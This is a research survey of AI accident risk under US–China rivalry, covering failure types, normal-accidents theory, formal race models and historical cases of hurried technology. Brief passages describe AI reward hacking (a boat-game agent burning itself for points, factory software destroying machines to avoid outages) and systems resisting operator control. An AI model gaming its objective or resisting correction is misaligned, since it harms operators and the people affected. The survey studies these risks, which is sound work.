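# AI accident risk under US–China competition: what policy research organisations have argued and proposed

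## What counts as an AI accident, and who studies the risk?

An AI accident is harm that an artificial intelligence system causes without its developer or operator intending it. Since about 2018, policy research organisations in the United States, China and Europe have argued that rivalry between Washington and Beijing could make serious accidents more likely. They worry that armed forces and companies that fear falling behind will deploy systems before they understand them. The subject covers both military software and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

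An AI accident differs from misuse or an attack in that nobody wanted the harm. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), imagine an accident in which a driverless taxi's cameras mistake a singer's face on a bus advertisement for a pedestrian. The taxi brakes and another car hits it. In misuse, the system does what its operator asks, but the operator means harm, as when a swindler has a chatbot write fraudulent emails. In an attack, an outsider deliberately makes somebody else's system fail. Researchers once caused computer vision systems to ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. A person who did that on a public road would be attacking every car that relied on such a system.

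Accidents and attacks are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Arnold and Toner discuss stickers placed by an attacker together with unintentional glitches, because the same fragility lets either one fool a camera. A government may also struggle to tell from outside whether an accident or an attack has blacked out a rival's power grid.

Loss of control is a narrower term for cases in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. The taxi crash does not qualify, because engineers can withdraw the faulty software the same day. Some older texts use the phrase loosely for any case in which an institution no longer controls what it has built.

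### Three kinds of technical failure

Arnold and Toner sort technical failures into robustness, specification and assurance, a division they credit to the safety team at the AI company DeepMind.

A system lacks robustness if unusual inputs make it malfunction. Machine learning software derives its rules from examples, and its output can be badly wrong when conditions in the field differ even subtly from those examples. In one of the brief's invented scenarios, a US missile defence system can fire interceptors on its own. Odd atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait produce a glare on the horizon, which the software classifies as a series of missile launches, and the system fires interceptors. Chinese early-warning radar detects them, and Chinese commanders, who believe they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. Arnold and Toner based the story partly on the Soviet false alarm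 of 1983, when an officer doubted his computer and did not pass on its warning as genuine, but their imagined system leaves no time for an officer to make that judgement.

Specification failures arise when the written objective captures only part of what people want. In another scenario, managers of a chip factory set their software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software overheats and destroys the factory's lithography machines, each worth over $100 million. With no chips to package, the packaging line never starts, so it has no outages. Researchers call this reward hacking and have seen it repeatedly in the laboratory. In one video game, an AI system learned to set its boat on fire because doing so earned points.

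Assurance is the ability of people to monitor a system and step in. Engineers can test older automated systems exhaustively or analyse them mathematically. A modern AI model performs millions or billions of calculations for each action, so its developers check a sample of its decisions, which tells them how it behaves on average but very little about extreme cases. Users also stop checking after months of good results. The dispatchers in the brief, for example, watch software send ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens and assume there must be a good reason. Even an alert operator may be too slow for a system that acts in microseconds. Arnold and Toner also allow for loss of control in the strict sense, in which a system resists control, by design or through a strategy it acquired in training.

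All these stories are fiction, though most draw on a real incident. The accidents that Arnold and Toner could document in 2021 were smaller: crashes of self-driving cars, false arrests after faulty facial recognition, and a racially biased algorithm used in hospitals. Their brief is good evidence that the three kinds of failure exist, but it doesn't estimate how often a failure would grow into a disaster. It only lists conditions that should make a disaster more likely, including competitive pressure and the use of one model in many places, where a single flaw can appear everywhere at once.

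### Normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why technological systems can be expected to have accidents even when every component has passed its tests. The theory concerns two properties. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee or follow. Tight coupling means that each step triggers the next with too little slack for anyone to intervene. As PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) summarises the theory, a system with high levels of both will almost inevitably have a major accident over time, whatever safety measures people add. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

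In one of CSET's scenarios, an engineer at a regional grid operator is doing routine debugging and accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed. The data show a huge oversupply of electricity. A utility's software, working as intended, reads the feed, calculates that the utility's plants are about to lose money and shuts several of them down. The engineer notices the mistake within seconds, but the region has already lost power.

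*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper on the safety of complex systems, criticises Perrow's theory as unnecessarily pessimistic about what designers can do. Ding (2024) raises a different objection, using a military case. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators blamed a software timing error that made the system track incoming missiles less precisely the longer the computer ran. The system was complex and tightly coupled, as Perrow's theory requires. But technical specialists already knew of the error and had written a patch. They did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that soldiers would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

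The disagreement matters for policy. If Perrow is right about military AI, extra safeguards add complexity, and the sure remedy is to loosen the coupling between its parts or not use the system. If Dhahran is the better guide, preventing accidents depends a good deal on whether developers know how soldiers use their product and how quickly known fixes reach the field. This more hopeful view also gives governments something to exchange.

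### From faults to catastrophes

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers consider AI systems and their surroundings together in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank. They first distinguish catastrophes from existential events, which public debate tends to conflate. A catastrophe demands the highest level of response from a state and initially exceeds its ability to manage. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Drexel and Withers focus on catastrophes, which they consider less speculative and nearer in time.

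Their framework has four dimensions, each with a guiding question.

| Dimension | Question | Some of the issues |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | What dangers come from things that AI newly makes possible? | Dangerous abilities, including some that developers discover only after release |
| Technical safety challenges | How can technical failures raise the risk? | Robustness, specification gaming, loss of control |
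| Integration into complex systems | How can AI disrupt a high-risk system that adopts it? | Tight coupling, excessive trust, loss of human skill |
| Conditions of development | How do the circumstances of AI's making affect its safety? | Corporate and geopolitical competition, weak safety cultures, too little safety research |

CSET's three failure types fit mostly into the second row and Perrow's theory into the third. The fourth row adds to the study of US–China rivalry by treating competition itself as a cause of danger. Drexel and Withers expect the worst outcomes when issues from several rows occur together. They also consider catastrophes that start in China especially likely, though this claim is contested. The framework covers more than accidents, since its first row includes the use of AI to make biological weapons, which is misuse.

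### How the focus moved

The early work was about armed forces. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, accepted the American military's pursuit of technological superiority but argued that superiority does not amount to security. He argued that deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent mistakes. New technology also spreads, often to states with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets, so American success tends to increase the number of risky systems over time. Danzig thought that keeping "humans in the loop" helped little and would help less over time, and that nobody could reliably estimate the resulting risk. He wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents and design systems that recover from failure. He also wanted it to work with its opponents on agreed reporting systems and common contingency plans, because another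 country's runaway software or escaped pathogen could become an American problem.

A 2018 CNAS commentary in Foreign Policy warned that interacting weapons could produce a "flash war", much as trading algorithms have sent stock markets tumbling within minutes. Exchanges have installed circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock, but battlefields have no equivalent.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 turned attention to frontier models. A year later, 28 countries affirmed in the Bletchley Declaration that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm, and Drexel and Withers wrote their primer during the debate that followed. Researchers still study military questions, and CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project now lists nuclear stability alongside biological risk and the governance of AI chips. Misuse has meanwhile received more attention. *Artificial Intelligence and Global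 Risk* (2026), a framework for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute, lists cyber operations, synthetic media and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the dangers that AI worsens.

More recent work is about how governments should respond when something goes wrong. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers (November 2025), recommends that Washington rehearse its response to AI incidents, review each one afterwards and discuss real-time response with other countries, "including adversaries". An incident channel, an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI incident, would be a small further step. The argument for safety has also changed. Danzig told the military that superiority brings its own dangers, whereas Egan and colleagues tell an administration committed to American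 AI dominance that a disaster could set AI back, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. At RAND, Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise presents risk management as a core element of competitive strategy.

### The organisations and their money

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded a good part of this literature. According to its *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*, it gave CNAS $260,000 in August 2017 so that Danzig could finish a manuscript on technological risk, presumably the later *Technology Roulette*, and present his ideas to military and intelligence officials. Its main reason was "broad alignment" with his concerns. Helen Toner, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, co-wrote CSET's brief on accidents four years later. Open Philanthropy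 also gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington $118,307 to explore projects on "AI accident risk in the context of technology competition", and gave a Stanford centre $67,000 for the same purpose. It later gave larger sums for general AI work. CNAS received $5.1 million over three years, and an agreement announced by CSET raised that centre's funding above $100 million over five years, most of it from Open Philanthropy.

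A funder with a settled view of the problem chose many of these organisations for grants. That does not make their research wrong, but it does make their agreement weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Other money comes from governments and industry. CNAS lists the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and an office of the US Air Force among its largest donors for the year to September 2023. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a study of think tank funding, reports that foreign governments have given Brookings $17.1 million since 2019.

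| Organisation | Country | Type | Main contribution | Funding, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | US | Defence think tank | *Technology Roulette*, *Catalyzing Crisis*, work on incident response | Open Philanthropy, Northrop Grumman, US Defense Department and others |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | US | University research centre | Three failure types; analysis of recorded incidents | Mainly Open Philanthropy |
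| RAND | US | Non-profit research institute | Risk management as part of national AI strategy | — |
| Brookings Institution | US | Think tank | Unofficial US–China talks on AI and security | Foreign governments, among others |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | US | Think tank | Study of AI in a Taiwan crisis | — |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | US | Think tank | Policy for frontier models | — |
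| Institute for Security and Technology (IST) | US | Think tank | Complex military accidents; crisis communication | Open Philanthropy, among others |
| Center for American Progress | US | Think tank | Policy proposals on US–China AI risk | — |
| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Tsinghua University | China | University research centre | Brookings' partner in unofficial talks | — |
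| Concordia AI | China | Social enterprise | Reports in English on AI safety in China | — |

The talks between Brookings and CISS are a Track II dialogue, in which scholars and former officials discuss matters of state without speaking for their governments.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay, accuses Washington think tanks of having been "uncritical supporters" of US policies against China's AI industry. It singles out CSET as an early source of the idea that America could hold China back by cutting off key technologies, above all advanced chips. It says former CSET officials later drove export controls from inside the Biden administration. It argues that those controls have blocked an international safety regime, which cannot work without China, and have raised the risk of conflict over Taiwan.

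Both organisations have standing statements of independence, which were not written in response to the essay. CSET's *Funding Policy* commits the centre to independent analysis and says that policymakers' questions and staff judgement determine its research agenda. CNAS claims sole editorial control over its work and takes no institutional positions, so its reports represent only their authors' views.

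The essay's case against CSET rests on careers, funding and the centre's influence on export controls. That case is weaker against the writing on accidents, some of which recommends the cooperation that the essay wants. In 2018, Danzig urged working with opponents, and Arnold and Toner saw accident prevention as a possible way to engage with China. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* grant paid for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on confidence-building measures, steps such as notification that lower the chance of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. Still, most of these authors write for the US government and take American leadership in AI as the goal, which may affect what they choose to study.

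### What their methods can establish

No one has yet observed a large sample of AI catastrophes, so researchers rely on indirect methods, most often historical analogy. A case such as Dhahran can prove that a certain kind of failure happens, and so refute a theory that rules it out. But it can't be used to estimate the probability of failure in a different technology, and writers who search history for disasters will find some however rare they are.

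Expert judgement fills some of the gap but dates quickly, so any judgement about what AI can endanger should be given with its date. In June 2024 Drexel and Withers wrote that deep learning systems did not yet significantly alter existing catastrophic risks, at least in any obvious way. Seventeen months later Withers and his co-authors reported that leading models had progressed from completing software tasks that take a person about five minutes, with GPT-4, to tasks that take more than two hours, with GPT-5.

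Scenario exercises test how people respond to an invented crisis. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) ran a workshop on an unfolding crisis over Taiwan and found that tools meant to speed up decisions also produce more data, which officials must then take time to weigh and authenticate. In *Responding to the Unknown*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes a similar exercise it held in April 2025 on dangers that included AI system failures. Such exercises are good at exposing problems that planners had missed, but participants know that nobody will die, and the designers decide what goes wrong.

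Records of real incidents provide firmer evidence. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses a public database of hundreds of reported incidents to trace how harm occurs. The database includes only what people have reported, so it probably omits most military failures and many near misses inside companies.

Formal models instead begin with assumptions. Researchers write equations for competitors who must each decide how much speed to give up for safety, then work out when the race becomes more dangerous. The results are certain if the assumptions hold, but the mathematics cannot show whether governments and AI companies behave like the competitors in the equations.

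## Why might rivalry make accidents more likely?

The argument that rivalry makes accidents more likely rests on four claims: being first with a powerful technology is valuable, making it safe takes time, each competitor fears that the other will skip the safety work, and both therefore take more risk than either wants. Researchers use the term "racing dynamics" for this pressure to move faster for fear that a rival will get there first. Each claim depends on an assumption that could be false, and the formal models differ mostly in which of these assumptions they keep.

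The first link assumes that the winner gains something the loser can't get by arriving a little later. Analysts disagree on whether the United States and China are in a race of that kind, but believing that they are may have the same effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes.

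The second link assumes a safety–performance trade-off, in which a developer gives up speed or capability for added safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft on races between states, gives a nuclear example. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could act even if they lost contact with him. He knew that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command", but tighter control would have meant a slower response.

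The third link, fear of the other side's haste, depends on neither competitor being able to credibly promise restraint. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* compares this problem to a game in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed. RAND sees a similar choice for Washington and Beijing, each of which may push ahead for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cooperation would give the two countries the most economic growth, but that they end up sabotaging each other in a single round of the game Root models.

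The last step in this argument assumes that an accident would hurt others besides the party that caused it, or that losing seems nearly as bad as an accident. Otherwise each side would have enough reason to be careful. Ordinary investment theory predicts that people facing extreme uncertainty will wait, but Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. He explains this with a game in which each country tries to move first.

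The first nuclear test is an imperfect historical example of rivalry leading people to accept the risk of an accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but some worry remained until the test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to build the bomb partly to American fear of a German one. But Germany surrendered two months before the test, so that fear explains why the programme began better than why the physicists went through with the test.

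### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument as a short mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so adding one unit of safety lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the outcome, because their AI is never built.

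In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's safe success would be, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). They leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

Suppose now that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by choosing a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the follower compares two options:

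- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so this option is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower.
- It can undercut the leader by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. It then wins, and succeeds with about that probability, so this option is worth about s − Δ.

The follower gains by undercutting the leader's safety level when s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. A leader that wants to stay ahead therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e. If Δ/e is 1 or more, it can be completely safe. At exactly Δ/e, the follower gains nothing from further cuts because the extra danger cancels the value of winning. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the other.

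Here is the result for a lead of 0.3, which is worth three-tenths of the distance between no precautions and total safety.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it lets the leader win | Follower's payoff if it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The technology and the size of the lead are the same in every row. Only enmity, or how strongly the teams feel about losing, varies. As it falls, the chance of disaster drops from 70% to zero. When enmity is below 0.3, the leading team remains fully safe.

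The middle row also shows how both teams can end up with more risk than either wants. With a safety level of 0.6, the leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3. If the follower could promise not to undercut the leader on safety, the leader would choose total safety, raising its own expected payoff to 1 and the follower's to 0.5. But the leader couldn't rely on that promise, because a follower facing a fully safe leader could cut its own safety to just under 0.7, win, and get more than 0.5.

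Nobody has measured e or Δ for the United States and China, so the percentages apply only to the example. The model also assumes that each team chooses once and that the winner takes everything. It does show that a leader can be reckless even if it cares about avoiding disaster, and that under these rules safety is worst when the leader is only slightly ahead of a bitter rival.

### What competitors know about each other

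Armstrong and colleagues' strangest finding is about how much the teams know about capability. They assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. When μ is near 0, the teams are almost equal, so cutting corners decides who wins, and the only stable outcome is that no team takes precautions. They then compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's capability. For two teams, their formulas give the following results.

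| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, e = 1 and μ = 2 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/2e | 0% | 50% |
| Own capability only | c/(1 + e) | 33% | 78% |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 42% | 67% |

A race is usually safer, and never more dangerous, when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team without this information has to consider that it might win without cutting corners, in which case cutting them would add danger for no benefit. A team that knows it is weak has less reason to hold back, as does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

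Either of the other two cases can be the safer one. If teams know only their own capability, the winner takes big risks only when every team is weak, which becomes rare as μ rises. If they know every team's capability, the winner takes big risks whenever the two best teams are close, which happens more often. Secrecy about rivals is therefore safer when skill matters a great deal or enmity is very high, and openness can be safer when both are low. More competitors increase the danger in the first and third cases. In the second, where teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if μ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

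This result is a poor argument for secrecy between governments. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement would need. The teams in their model also cannot observe a rival and respond. Later models allow this, and information looks much more useful in them.

### Races between states

In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states compete over time. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1, which is Armstrong's scale moved down by one. Unlike in Armstrong's model, each state can wait, deciding in every period whether to deploy the technology and which version to use. The most powerful version its knowledge allows is also the riskiest, while a weaker version it understands better is safer. Knowledge grows by chance, so a state that is behind may catch up. A state that has fully mastered the technology can no longer cause a disaster with it.

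A narrow lead is always more dangerous than a wide one in Armstrong's model with known capabilities. Stafford and colleagues find that it depends on the laggard. What matters is the product of two numbers, enmity and the effectiveness of the laggard's cruder technology:

- If the product is very low, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- In a middle range the laggard still waits, because the gamble isn't worth it, but both states deploy once they are level. A tie is then more dangerous than a gap.
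- If the product is high, the laggard gambles on technology it barely understands. Catching up would let it get the same performance from a version it understood better, so the gap is more dangerous than the tie.

The proof also requires other conditions, such as little risk from deploying a well-understood version, though calculations with other values mostly gave the same pattern. If that pattern holds for the real contest, widening America's lead over China could raise or lower the danger. China might wait if it had no realistic chance of winning, but might not if it were hostile and behind but capable. Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results to manage the gap. They see more promise in reducing enmity, and doing so never increases the risk in their model.

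They also find that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. Neither state uses the most powerful version before mastering the technology if each deployment carries a disaster risk above about 20%. At 18%, states that are level with each other find it worth using. At 16%, both states use it at every stage, and the total chance of a disaster jumps. Further cuts to the risk of each deployment lower the total risk only from that point on.

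People take more chances when each chance becomes less dangerous, an effect called risk compensation. It matters most between moderate rivals, who would otherwise have held back. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using the dangerous version of a technology already, so they gain more when it becomes safer. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers may sometimes do better to delay sharing a safety advance until it reduces the danger substantially.

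Where the model allows several stable outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk. Real governments may fail to find it, so the risk could be higher than reported.

### The models of 2026

In most newer models the competitors are companies, so applying the results to governments takes an extra step. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI, on balance, to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. The same would be true of a country. But the critical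 size depends on the number of competitors, and it isn't clear whether to count the United States and China as two competitors or to count each of their AI companies separately.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when self-interested rivals would voluntarily pace themselves by limiting the speed of development so that safety work can keep up. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until one firm's technology gets ahead of the safety research. Both firms then face the risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both, and this risk can grow as the technology moves further ahead.

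The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them.

| Effective hazard of racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race; lasting pacing cannot hold |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing can hold |
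| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing can hold; unconditional racing cannot |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9, which lies between the limits of 0.5 and 1, so the firms could either pace together or race. Two firms that are level each earn 0.4 for every unit of initial profit if they pace together, and about 0.345 if they race. But a firm with a small lead earns only 0.340 if it slows down and its rival never does. Each firm would rather pace if it expects the other to do the same.

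In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by betraying the other, even if the other cooperates. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the comparison, and that rejection is correct for Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. There, the two firms lack assurance that the other will cooperate, which is easier to provide than a change in what they want.

The dilemma returns when firms can hide their capabilities from each other. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay before a rival can see new progress. During the delay, a firm can build a lead by racing in secret and keep it after the rival finds out. If the delay is too long, pacing breaks down in much of the middle range, even though both firms would prefer it. Above that range's upper limit, pacing can survive any delay.

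This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' older model, in which knowledge of rivals increases the danger. The results differ because a team in that model makes only one choice after learning its rival's position, and can never respond to what the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can punish cheating, so information makes restraint possible. Washington and Beijing watch each other for years, so the newer model fits them better, provided that each can detect what the other is building.

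Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the US and China. The firms in their model care only about lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if competitors also counted the harm to society. A government presumably counts more of that harm than a company does, but it may also care more about beating its rival than the firms in the model do.

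Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how large the effect of rivalry might be for three AI companies. The companies go through a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research.

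| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule sets the research share of all three | 69 months | 6% |

Gan separates two reasons for racing. Each company bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds (the hazard externality), and companies compete for commercial leadership. This competition accounts for 39% to 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, depending on which reason Gan removes first, and about 65% on average. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%.

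The levels in the table are inputs or follow closely from them. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. He calls the numbers illustrative. The common rule cuts that share to 0.06%, which is close to a complete halt.

The comparison between one-sided and shared restraint is more useful than the risk levels themselves. If one company adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of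 the prize, and if the prize is small, rivals may speed up when one company slows down slightly. Neither result is evidence that a pledge would work if rivals had no reason to believe it.

Gan also finds risk compensation, but in a milder form than Stafford and colleagues do. When he makes every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the companies race faster, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six US companies signed in September 2026, to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race, because it provides for audits but does not limit speed.

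### When rivalry need not reduce safety

Each of these models assumes a trade-off between safety and winning, but some precautions don't involve one. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong's model, suggested that teams may need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. For example, the timing error in the Patriot battery at Dhahran endangered the soldiers the battery protected and also made it a poor weapon, so the patch would have improved both safety and performance. If safety added to a team's score in Armstrong's model instead of subtracting from it, even the most hostile rivals would choose total safety. Stafford and colleagues accept that the best design for beating an adversary can also reduce some shared risks, but they think significant trade-offs are common enough to matter. Making a system more reliable probably helps with both safety and winning,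 while requiring a human decision before a weapon fires often involves a trade-off because it takes time.

Catastrophe would also be less likely if arriving first brought a smaller advantage. In Gan's main case, a company that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of commercial leadership, compared with one in three if all three arrive together. Halving the importance of a head start lengthens the race from 18 months to 29 and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. A military technology that a rival could copy or counter within months would also give its inventor less reason to hurry.

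Rivalry should also do less damage when a failure mainly hurts the state that caused it. Suppose we change Armstrong's model so that a disaster leaves the other team unharmed and free to succeed later, an outcome worth 1 to that team instead of 0. A follower then has a reason to stand back and let a reckless leader fail. The same comparison as before gives the leader a safety level of (1 + Δ)/(1 + e), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety rises from 0.3 to 0.65 and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 35%.

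That is a large improvement, but the leader still cuts corners on safety. Stafford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a version of their own model. When an accident mainly hurts the state responsible, states no longer have a reason to deploy first just to prevent a rival's accident, but the reward for being first still pushes them to take risks. They cite the US military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

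## What evidence shows that competition weakens safety?

Race models assume that competitors give up some safety to gain speed. Evidence that this happens in practice has to show that a competitor dropped a safeguard because of a rival. To support the argument about US–China competition, it also has to show that the rival was a foreign state. If most of the pressure comes from other companies, an agreement between the two governments would help only if it also restrained competition at home.

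Policy researchers have looked for evidence that competition weakens safety mainly in accidents with older technologies. In 2026, two academics tested the idea on volunteers, and AI companies and US officials made decisions directly relevant to it.

### Accidents with hurried technology

Paul Scharre of CNAS rejects the phrase "AI arms race", but in *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay for Foreign Affairs, he argued that the perception of a race would prompt countries to rush unsafe systems into use. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) supported the argument with cases.

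His most detailed example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Engineers had planned 103 tests of a condition called vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own turbulent air and loses lift. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33. In April 2000 an Osprey entered that condition and crashed, killing 19 people. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

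This is good evidence that haste can kill, but the haste came from a funding deadline, and Scharre's account mentions no rival aircraft or country. His F-35 fighter example has the same limitation. The Pentagon put the F-35 into production before its first test flight, which the Pentagon's own top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice". Yet the programme took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment. Scharre uses it to argue that slow military bureaucracy doesn't necessarily protect against rash decisions, because a programme can take decades and still skip an essential step.

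He uses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to make a different point, that an institution can distort its own view of risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters recommended a delay because of the cold. NASA had no close competitor, but its managers wanted to keep up a rapid launch schedule and pushed back until the company gave way. The cold stiffened the seals in a booster, hot gas escaped, and all seven astronauts died.

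The Boeing 737 MAX is a much better example of competition weakening safety. Two of these airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software malfunctioned. Boeing was trying to keep up with its European competitor Airbus. According to *Boeing 737 Max*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, the company wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots on a simulator, so it avoided design changes that would have required this training. One engineer complained that "the training differences held us back". The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) adds that Boeing knowingly withheld information about the design flaw from regulators, and compares the company's position with that of AI developers competing to build AGI.

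Even in Boeing's case, competition is only part of the explanation. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) examines failures of organisation, leadership and culture. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that people at Boeing understood the technology, but managers and engineers put profits before safety, did not think through the consequences, or did not speak up loudly enough. Competition from Airbus gave Boeing a reason to hurry, but many companies with strong competitors still listen to their engineers.

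The table adds some cases used by other writers.

| Case | Did somebody drop a safeguard? | Was a rival the reason? | What kind of rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-22 Osprey, crash of April 2000 | Yes, 70 of 103 planned tests | No sign of it; the manager blamed a funding deadline | None |
| F-35 fighter | Yes, production came before the first test flight | Not shown | None named |
| Challenger, 1986 | Yes, managers overrode a recommendation to wait | No, the launch schedule was | None |
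| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Yes, in design, training and disclosure | Yes, in large part | A foreign company |
| Self-driving cars | Scharre gives no details | Possibly | Other companies |
| Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991 | A known fix was late | No | None |
| First nuclear test, 1945 | Physicists went ahead despite a remaining worry | For starting the programme, less so for the test | A foreign state |
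| Leaks from Soviet biological weapons laboratories | Not shown | For having the laboratories | A foreign state |

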